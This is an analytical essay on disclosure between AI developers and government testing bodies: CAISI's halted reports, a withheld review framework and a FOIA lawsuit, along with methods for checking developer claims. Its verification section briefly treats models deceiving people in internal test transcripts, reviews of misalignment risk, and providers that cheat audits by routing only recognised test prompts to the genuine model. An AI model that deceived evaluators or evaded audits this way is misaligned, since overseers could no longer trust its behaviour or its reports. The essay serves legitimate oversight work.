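The amount that a testing body publishes is a poor measure of how much the developer told it. An evaluator can know a great deal about a model while the public learns almost nothing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, but readers got mostly the conclusions. Conversely, the American and British institutes published a full report on OpenAI's o1 in 2024, although they had to work around faults in the version they received.

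When a testing body is free to publish, its silence can still be weak evidence that the developer told it little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers publish a report after 30% of the tests in which a developer told them a lot and after 10% of those in which it told them little. A reader who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should put the chance of a well-informed test at 75% if a report appears and at about 44% if none does. If the government forbids all reports, none appears in either case, so the reader's estimate stays at 50%. The American testing body has apparently been under such a ban since June 2026.

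### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on leading models. Accounts of the story differ on how long the halt was meant to last. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a pause while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, issued a week earlier. The order's main deadlines passed at the start of August, but in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

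Some accounts exaggerated what the public had lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations as "a public track record of more than forty evaluations", although NIST was counting tests rather than published reports.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt on 26 June. Budd (2026) wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and said that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also supported a role for the National Security Agency alongside CAISI.

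Budd cites two published evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of DeepSeek models. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so CAISI could test them without asking the company for anything. Reports like these don't show how much American developers share. The loss of reports like the one on o1, in which the testers described what they had received, matters more for judging that.

### The August framework and the lawsuit

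At the start of August, the administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and decided not to publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official as saying that things being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies would see the details. The executive order classifies the government's hacking benchmarks, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it.

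Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The text was still not public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. On 7 August, it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four agencies, including Cairncross's office. The request also covered the companies involved, the legal authority behind the framework, and the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and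 AI companies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

By 1 September, no agency had produced a record, and Protect Democracy sued. The complaint alleges that the government now runs a "secret de facto regulatory regime", in which it decides which models companies may release, when and to whom. Formally, the framework is voluntary. The best support for the allegation predates the framework. In June, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive that led it to suspend two models. The directive shows what the government can do to a developer, but it relied on a different legal power.

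The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
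| Text of the framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

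"Privilege" here covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the text afterwards. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the grounds.

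Even if Protect Democracy won outright, outsiders still wouldn't know how much developers tell CAISI. Its requests did not go to NIST or ask for CAISI's agreements with developers. The framework's text might show what information the government asks for, but it couldn't show what any company sent.

### Who the testers answer to

Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to a story in The Information that Reuters summarised on 12 October. By then, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

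In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November, two former officials described informal reporting to a White House office. Their account fits this plan but doesn't confirm that the three officials moved.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April, the government dismissed a new director, Collin Burns, within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his dismissal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done both jobs.

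Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Companies might also share more information with it, since they have more to gain from pleasing the White House than from pleasing a small office in the Commerce Department.

If the centre announced that a developer had been completely open, outsiders would find the claim hard to judge because they wouldn't know whether the centre's staff could have announced the opposite. Cairncross's office refused the request for the framework and reportedly also made the September request to keep new models from AISI. One office may therefore influence which bodies test a model, what they publish and which records the public can get.

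### The case for secrecy and the objections

When Semafor asked the White House for its reasons in August, it did not answer, so the best statement of its case is the legal letter of 30 October. In it, the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it had drawn up the partner list from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

There are strong reasons to keep some of this material secret. Attackers could use a list of trusted partners to learn which organisations had early access to a powerful model, and try to steal it from them. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system could help attackers before defenders have fixed the flaw. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. If a company expected every document it sent to CAISI to become public, it would probably send fewer.

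These reasons apply much less to the framework's text. Officials had already gone through it with a select group of companies, some of which might never take part. They had not briefed others, and Semafor reported industry concern that those firms might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. A small developer would want to know who will read its documents, how the government will protect them and whether it can use them against the company. It can't find out without the terms, so secrecy could reduce the information testers receive.

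The objections come from people with different views on regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, criticized "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he expected the process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government's review covers failures like the Hugging Face break-in, so they may repeat its work or leave some failures unexamined. It contrasts the government's secrecy with the 37-page report on the incident that OpenAI published about six weeks afterwards, on the same day as the analysis by METR and Redwood Research. The comparison is only partly fair, because an account of a past failure is usually less dangerous to publish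 than a current test of what a model can attack. OpenAI's report does show that companies can publish useful detail about security without waiting years.

The government's claim that it could release no part of the framework is weaker. The executive order already makes public that a review can last up to 30 days and that trusted partners may get early access, so publishing the clauses that repeat these terms would reveal nothing new. Publishing the clauses on how the government handles a company's documents would help firms decide whether to join.

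### What outsiders can still use

#### System cards

A system card is often the best public source on a particular model. It can show that an outside group tested the model and, if the group wrote its own section, what the developer gave the group. METR's section in the Mythos 5.1 card shows both.

A card can't show that a test did not take place. The Mythos 5.1 card lists no tests by AISI, but readers could be sure that AISI lacked access only because its director confirmed it. A developer might leave out a test because the results were embarrassing or because the government had asked it to. Axios expected the framework to include nondisclosure requirements, which makes the absence of American government tests from a card especially hard to interpret.

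#### Statements by testers

Testers know what they received, so their statements are usually better evidence than a developer's description of its openness. NIST's statement that developers "frequently" supply models with weaker safeguards is good evidence that some do. It doesn't identify the companies or the models, and it dates from May, before the halt and the changes in leadership. Former officials can speak more freely, but they may not know what has happened since they left.

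Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Hsiao, Gizmodo and Budd all relied on the same Wall Street Journal article about the halt, so they add little evidence beyond that article. The Associated Press report in November is more useful because it came later and drew on its reporter's own sources.

#### Dates of access and release

The time between first access and release limits what testers could have done while the launch could still change. If a testing body received a model on Monday and the developer released it on Friday, the testers can't have completed the one to two weeks of automated work that AISI described. A longer period shows only that they had time for the work. They might have had the model for 30 days without receiving any documents about it.

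The public record often doesn't show when the government's access to a model began. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but doesn't give the date access began in either case.

Even the index of withheld records contains useful dates. The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was choosing who could have early access before it had finished writing the rules.

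#### Changes credited to testing

OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them, which shows that CAISI's findings reached people who could act on them. But CAISI may have found the flaws without OpenAI telling it much beforehand, since outsiders with ordinary accounts also find flaws. A change to something users can't see, such as the threshold at which a filter acts, would be somewhat better evidence that the testers had inside information.

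Outsiders can infer very little from a lack of reported changes. The testers may have found nothing, the developer may have ignored what they found, or it may have fixed a flaw without telling anyone.

#### Legislative oversight

Members of Congress can ask questions in public and, in some cases, see classified answers in private. A committee with subpoena power can also demand documents. A letter from one senator can't compel anything. More than four months after Senator Budd's letter, the centre was still not publishing.

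Budd asked about the publication of findings, but to learn how open developers are, legislators would need to ask what kinds of information each company supplied for each test, when, and what the testers requested but didn't get. If members of both parties saw the answers and reported no serious gaps, that would be real evidence of openness, though the public would have to trust their judgement. If they reported only that officials had briefed them, outsiders would learn almost nothing about the developers.

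#### Information requests

A FOIA request can produce a document or, failing that, evidence that it exists. The public now knows that the framework is seven pages long. Seven pages could hold a list of the information developers should supply, but the length doesn't show whether the framework includes one.

Requests also take a long time. Protect Democracy waited 84 days to be refused, even with a lawsuit, and in that time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one.

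FOIA also covers only existing records, so an agency doesn't have to write a new document to answer a question. If the testing centre keeps no list of what each developer supplied, a requester would have to reconstruct one from emails and attachments, many of which the government could withhold as confidential business information.

### The least a testing body could publish

A testing body could solve much of this problem by publishing a one-page record for each model on the day of its release. The record would describe the test conditions but not the results. The entries below are invented.

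| Item | Example entry | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Snapshot of 3 March; the developer changed the refusal training before release | Judging whether the findings apply to the released model |
| Time | 12 business days of access before release | Ruling out tests that would have taken longer |
| Model access | Queries, a helpful-only version, and filters that testers could switch off | Telling whether safeguards could have hidden an ability |
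| Information received | System prompt on day 1; developer's own scores on day 9 | Seeing what the testers knew and when they learned it |
| Information requested but withheld | Transcripts of internal tests; the developer cited hazardous content | Seeing the gaps and judging the reason |
| Effect of the gaps | Lower confidence in one conclusion | Telling minor gaps from serious ones |

This record wouldn't reveal the test questions or the scores, and it needn't mention which dangers the testers studied. Because it would appear only at release, it wouldn't disclose the existence of a secret model. If even the name of a category were sensitive, the record could include an entry such as "one further source, not disclosed", much as METR did for Mythos 5.1.

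A security objection could still arise in unusual cases. For example, an entry showing that testers had only two days might encourage attackers to look for flaws the testers had missed. The testing body could delay that entry for a month or two, but it should not delay the record just because a company would find it embarrassing.

The more serious objection is that developers take part voluntarily and might stop cooperating if their refusals were published. To avoid this, the testing body could publish only yearly totals, for instance that developers supplied their own test scores in 28 of 40 evaluations. Totals would protect individual companies and still show whether disclosure was improving. But they wouldn't help readers judge a particular model, and with only a handful of developers under agreement, a total of 0 or 40 would reveal what each had done.

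The testing body would write the record itself, so it could protect its relationship with a developer by leaving out an awkward refusal. An inspector general or a congressional committee could check a few records each year against the underlying files. This would take little time and wouldn't require publishing the files.

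## Telling substantive sharing from symbolic sharing

Even with a public record of what a developer supplied and withheld, outsiders would still have to judge whether the information mattered. Sharing is substantive if it can change an evaluator's tests or conclusions and the evaluator can check it. It is symbolic if it looks open but could not have changed a conclusion. The length of a disclosure is a poor guide to which kind it is. A one-line email saying that a filter was on during testing can invalidate a week of results, while a long safety policy may not affect any.

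### Six tests

The six tests below synthesize the evidence on what evaluators need and what they receive. No standards body has adopted them. They work best when applied to one item at a time, because a developer can share information about its safeguards well but share its test results badly.

| Test | Passing example | Failing example | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the information about the version tested? | A filter description that names the testers' snapshot and lists two changes planned before release | Results from a checkpoint two months older, with no account of later changes | Version names and dates, confirmed by a hash or repeated queries |
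| Could it have revealed a problem? | A helpful-only model's scores on hard hacking tasks | A statement of the company's commitment to safety | What the developer would have sent if the model were dangerous |
| Can the evaluator check it? | Scores with the questions, settings and transcripts | An attestation that internal tests raised no concerns | The evaluator's attempt to reproduce part of it |
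| Is it complete against a stated list, with omissions logged? | 18 of 20 agreed items, with a reason for each missing one | 18 documents in a shared folder, with no list | The agreed list, and the developer's internal index of tests |
| Did it arrive in time to change the tests or the release? | A description of the filters two weeks before testing | The same description on the eve of the launch | Arrival dates, compared with the dates of the test plan and the release decision |
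| Did it change anything? | Testers replace an attack that the developer has already blocked | Testers file the documents and carry on as planned | Successive drafts of the test plan and report, and the developer's record of fixes |

An item about an older version can still be useful if the developer lists the differences. The opposite error, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", is easier to miss. An audit may correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but fail to examine a riskier model, perhaps one that only staff use.

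To apply the second test, an evaluator compares what she received with what the developer would have sent about a dangerous model. A safety policy would read the same in both cases, so she learns nothing about the model from it, even if the developer is sincere. Scores on a test that every recent model passes have the same weakness. Raw scores on a hard test would differ, so they are informative even if they are reassuring this time.

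Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the third test matters. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could look for gaps in the argument but couldn't check it against the underlying data. For its review of the section on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data, so it could independently judge whether the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

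The list in the fourth test has to exist before the developer sends anything. Otherwise, the developer could fit the list to whatever it wanted to send. Charnock and colleagues' four types of information, plus version records and incident reports, make a reasonable first draft. Completeness is the hardest of the six to establish, since an evaluator can't confirm from the documents she has that no others exist. Brundage and colleagues consider this inherently difficult, if not impossible, at high levels of assurance, partly because a small change such as disabling a safety feature can have large consequences.

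The timing test has two deadlines, one for the tests and one for the release decision. If a developer reveals a known vulnerability after testing ends but a week before launch, the information is too late for the tests but can still inform the release decision. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. When testing is that short, developers need to share information about the model before they give evaluators access to it.

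### How an evaluator can check what she receives

#### Rerunning some of the developer's tests

After the developer has submitted all its results, the evaluator picks some of the tests at random and reruns them on the same model version with the developer's questions, code and settings. Brundage and colleagues include this check in AAL-2, the second of their four assurance levels, at which they expect auditors to be able to detect cherry-picked results.

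Suppose two of 20 reported results are wrong. If the evaluator reruns five at random, she has a 45% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. The developer doesn't know which five she will pick, so it risks being caught with every false result it reports.

Small differences between the developer's score and the evaluator's may be due to chance. If the developer reports that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the evaluator's rerun gives 42, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time if the tasks are independent trials. The evaluator should run more tasks before accusing the developer. A matching score can also be wrong, because a rerun with the developer's code repeats any mistake in that code. She can guard against this by running one or two of the tests with her own scaffold.

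#### Drawing transcripts at random

Suppose a developer holds 1,000 transcripts of its internal tests, and 50 of them (5%) show the model deceiving someone. The evaluator has time to read 60, which she picks at random. Each has a 95% chance of showing no deception, so the chance that all 60 show none is about 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Her sample will therefore contain at least one case of deception about 95% of the time. The exact figure is slightly higher, 95.8%, because she never draws the same transcript twice. At ten minutes each, 60 transcripts take ten hours to read, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000.

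A sample of 60 from 1,000 transcripts is likely to catch only fairly common problems. If 1% of the transcripts showed deception, an evaluator would have a 46% chance of drawing at least one, and she would need to read about 260 to raise that to 95%. If only one transcript showed deception, she would need to read 950 for the same chance. If she finds none in 60, she can conclude that the rate is probably below about 5%, but not that the model never deceives anyone.

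The calculation also assumes that she recognises every problem she reads. If she notices only 80% of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to about 91%.

More importantly, the draw has to be random. The developer should give the evaluator a numbered index of every transcript, and the evaluator should use a random number generator to choose which 60 to request. If the developer chose the 60 itself, or removed awkward runs before making the index, the 95% figure would not be valid. The evaluator can partly check the index against other records, such as the number of runs in the developer's own report.

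#### Confirming the model version

Red-team tests cover only known threats and can't establish which model is being tested, as *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on verifying AI services, points out. That paper and several others look to cryptography or secure hardware instead.

The simplest cryptographic tool is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the model's weights would almost certainly produce a different string. If the weights have the same hash during testing and after release, they have not changed. The system prompt, filters and tools need hashes of their own. A mismatch shows that something changed but not whether the change matters.

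If a developer calculates a hash on its own computers, evaluators still have to take its word for the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes having a secure enclave calculate the hash at training, testing and deployment. It estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that doing it without enclaves would be easier to spoof. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to whole tests, with the enclave producing a signed result for a public registry where users can check that they are dealing with the model that passed. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried out enclaves with Anthropic and AISI, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

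An evaluator can test whether the released model is the one it was given without any special hardware. It sends the same prompts many times to both models and checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from one model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test, in which the auditor looks for evidence against the assumption that the provider is honest. A dishonest provider could substitute a smaller model from the same family or a compressed copy of the right model, and the compressed copy is harder to detect.

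*API-TAIL* (2026) tests one such method, which measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The method wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model supplied one answer in ten, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These experiments used openly available models, whose probabilities anyone can calculate. An evaluator of a closed model would need the developer's log-probabilities or a large set of answers saved from the original test.

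A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this problem for methods that rely on specially constructed prompts, so an evaluator should use prompts that look like ordinary customer questions. Even then, it is better to treat an alarm as a reason to ask the developer what changed than as proof of cheating.

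#### Interviewing staff

Interviews help evaluators find what the documents leave out. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to speak to staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, partly to compare what people do with written policy. An evaluator could ask two engineers separately which internal test worried them most. If both name a test that isn't on the developer's list, she has found an omission she could not have found by reading. She learns less if both say that nothing worried them, especially if a company lawyer was in the room or the engineers remember colleagues who lost their jobs over contact with evaluators.

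An evaluator with her own access to internal systems depends less on what staff choose to mention. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The METR team with employee-like access could check for such a gap by searching Anthropic's records for evaluations that nobody had told the team about.

#### Penalties for false statements

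Random checks deter a developer only if failing one has consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing risk and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine may also be too small. If a false result had a 45% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $450,000, which could be less than a company earns by launching a week earlier.

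A voluntary agreement can include penalties that don't require a court. The testing body could report that a statement was false, lower its confidence in everything else the developer told it, or check a larger sample next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. They also recommend a fair process for settling disagreements, and suggest protected channels and rewards for employees who report that something is missing.

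A developer could have a named executive sign each important statement. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them. Signatures might also improve developers' statements, though the evidence doesn't cover that case.

### Why volume and procedure can replace substance

Researchers have studied a similar problem in American workplaces. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it. In a 1992 article summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations therefore had to work out what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance. Employers set up anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and special offices. Some of these worked, but many did little to prevent discrimination.

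Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined how judges treated such policies and procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge had examined each procedure or had simply treated its existence as evidence of fairness. Each procedure that a judge examined and found adequate was associated with a drop of about 70% in the employee's odds of winning anything, and each one that a judge accepted without real scrutiny was associated with a drop of about 67%. Judges accepted almost twice as many procedures without scrutiny as they examined and approved.

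Krieger and colleagues describe a case in which a company's policy was for employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but still counted the policy in the employer's favour.

The study can't prove that accepting a procedure caused a judge to rule for the employer, since some judges may have decided first and cited the procedure afterwards. But the pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so a wish to help employers probably doesn't explain all of it. *When organizations rule*, an earlier article by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues from the same research, traced how such procedures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in the courts.

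A minister who is told that a developer "provided extensive documentation through an established process" could easily infer, as those judges did, that the sharing must have been adequate because the process exists.

Auditing can add to the problem. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s and spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and the environment. According to Power, organisations formalised their work so that it could be audited, while people expected more of audits than they could deliver. A developer under similar pressure might write documents mainly to satisfy an auditor, who might then check that a safety review took place but not whether it could have stopped a launch. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges the success of Power's idea but challenges it.

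Social media is a closer comparison because its systems also change often. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) analyses audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act and argues that conventional compliance audits have inherent difficulty capturing how such systems behave over time. It recommends adding audits that run planned scenarios on the platform from outside and record the results. Government testers already do something similar when they query a model, so their main risk is that document review might gradually replace these experiments.

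The comparison with workplace law holds best where testing agreements share the conditions that encourage symbolic compliance. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identifies three: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. Testing agreements are often at least as vague as the law on discrimination. No agreed measure exists of how dangerous a model is, so outcomes may never reveal that a developer shared little. Intermediaries are becoming more important as companies hire auditors and lawyers to interpret their commitments.

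The comparison is weaker in other respects. Judges had to infer an employer's motives from written and spoken evidence after the event, whereas testers can run the model to check whether the documents are accurate. Testers also usually know more about AI than judges know about personnel management. But an employee's lawyer had a strong incentive to challenge a bad procedure, and no one in a testing agreement is responsible for doing so.

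Formal procedures can be substantive. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring and promotion plans with concrete targets that employers were accountable for increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. The equivalent in a testing agreement would be a list of specific items the developer must supply by set dates, so that compliance can be checked.

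### Two agreements compared

Under two invented agreements, testers have a model for the 20 working days before release. Under the first, the developer sends 400 pages of policies and summaries of its own tests three days before release. Under the second, the developer sends 30 pages, its raw test results and a log of what it left out, 25 working days before release. The table gives each agreement 0 for failing a test, 1 for partly passing and 2 for passing.

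| Test | 400 pages, 3 days before release | 30 pages and raw results, 25 working days before |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | 2: describes the version for release, which the testers also have | 2: names the testers' snapshot |
| Could reveal a problem | 1: average scores, among many policies | 2: includes every failed run |
| Checkable | 0: no questions, settings or transcripts | 2: testers can recalculate every score |
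| Complete, with omissions logged | 0: no list | 1: four omissions, one without a reason |
| In time | 0: testing is nearly over | 2: a week before testing starts |
| Changed anything | 0: no change to the tests, report or product | 2: testers replaced two planned tests |
| Total | 3 of 12 (25%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |

At two minutes a page, one person could read the 400 pages in about 13 hours. The main difficulty is that the testers couldn't design a new test, run it and check the results in the time left. One advantage of the late delivery is that a document written that close to the launch is more likely to describe the model the public will get.

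Now suppose the testers learn, a week after release, that the raw results in the 30-page package came from an older checkpoint, which the developer had labelled with the wrong version name. The testers can still recalculate every score in the package, but they can no longer use the results to judge the released model. The agreement's score for the first test falls from 2 to 0, which lowers its total to 9 of 12, or 75%. That still looks like a good agreement, and it is three times the score of the 400 pages.

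The score of 2 for changing the tests may even reflect a harmful change. Perhaps the older checkpoint failed every virology question, so the testers dropped their virology tests and spent the time testing for hacking ability instead. If the developer later trained the model on more biology, the testers had dropped the tests they needed.

Giving more weight to the first test doesn't solve this. Lowering the mislabelled package's score to 25% would require giving that test about 72% of the total weight, and a developer that identified the version correctly but shared nothing else of value would then score 72%.

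It is better to look first for failures that void an item, then describe any other failures without adding them up. Results from a version other than the one released, with no account of the differences, should not count as evidence about the released model. Nor should an item that would have looked the same for a dangerous model. An item that arrives too late is void for this release but may help with the next one. An item that can't be checked or has gaps deserves less weight but may still be useful. In the mislabelled package, the 30 pages about the safeguards could still count as evidence even though the test results do not.

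### Weighted scores for safety frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues used a careful weighted average to score 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks. They grouped 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, with a written description of what each level required. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

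An average works better for scoring frameworks than for scoring testing agreements, because one missing part of a framework doesn't void the others. A framework with no internal audit can still contain a useful plan for protecting model weights. The averages still hide differences that matter to a reader worried about safeguards. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored 22% for identifying risks and only 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA scored 14% for each.

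Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework contained a commitment without judging its quality. They also acknowledge that they assessed documents rather than practice, so a company could score well and then break its word. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The choice of criteria also affects the rankings. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, another assessment that used a broader set of evidence, gave them 5% and 20%.

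Parts of the method would be worth copying. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider", and the paper publishes the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. It also calculates that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A testing body could similarly ask each developer to match the best version of each item that any developer has already supplied.

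### Do the tests reward paperwork or penalise safe models?

One objection is that any scoring system rewards companies for producing documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong practices but sparse documentation might score below one with weaker practices but clearer documents. Brundage and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, under which people optimise for a measure once it becomes a target.

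The six tests require some paperwork, including a list, a log and a record of dates. But developers get no credit for long documents or for having a procedure, and the evaluator should mark an item as checkable only after trying to check part of it. A developer could do well on the tests with a ten-minute call in which an engineer explains why the model keeps failing with a certain tool, if a tester then changes her set-up and the model's score rises. The only document needed would be a dated note of the call. Developers could still learn to produce convincing logs, so testers have good reason to vary what they check and choose it at random.

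The last test, whether the information changed anything, counts changes to the evaluator's tests or confidence as well as changes to the product. This answers a second objection, that it penalises safe models. The objection would be serious if only product changes counted, because a developer with a harmless model and accurate documents may have nothing to fix. In the earlier example of one clean result, there was nothing to fix, but the developer's help made a pass much more reassuring.

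Testers can also decide in advance how they would respond to bad news. They might write that if the developer's own hacking score is above 40%, they will add a week of expert testing. If the score turns out to be 15%, they don't add the week, but the item should still pass because the plan shows that the score could have changed the testing.

Even so, one evaluation in which nothing changed is weak evidence of symbolic sharing, and this test should never void an item by itself. A series of such evaluations is stronger evidence. If, for example, useful information changes the tests in 30% of evaluations, and the evaluations are independent, there is a 70% chance of no change in a single evaluation but only about a 3% chance of no change in ten in a row (0.7^10). After ten such evaluations, the testing body should ask whether anyone is using what the developers send.
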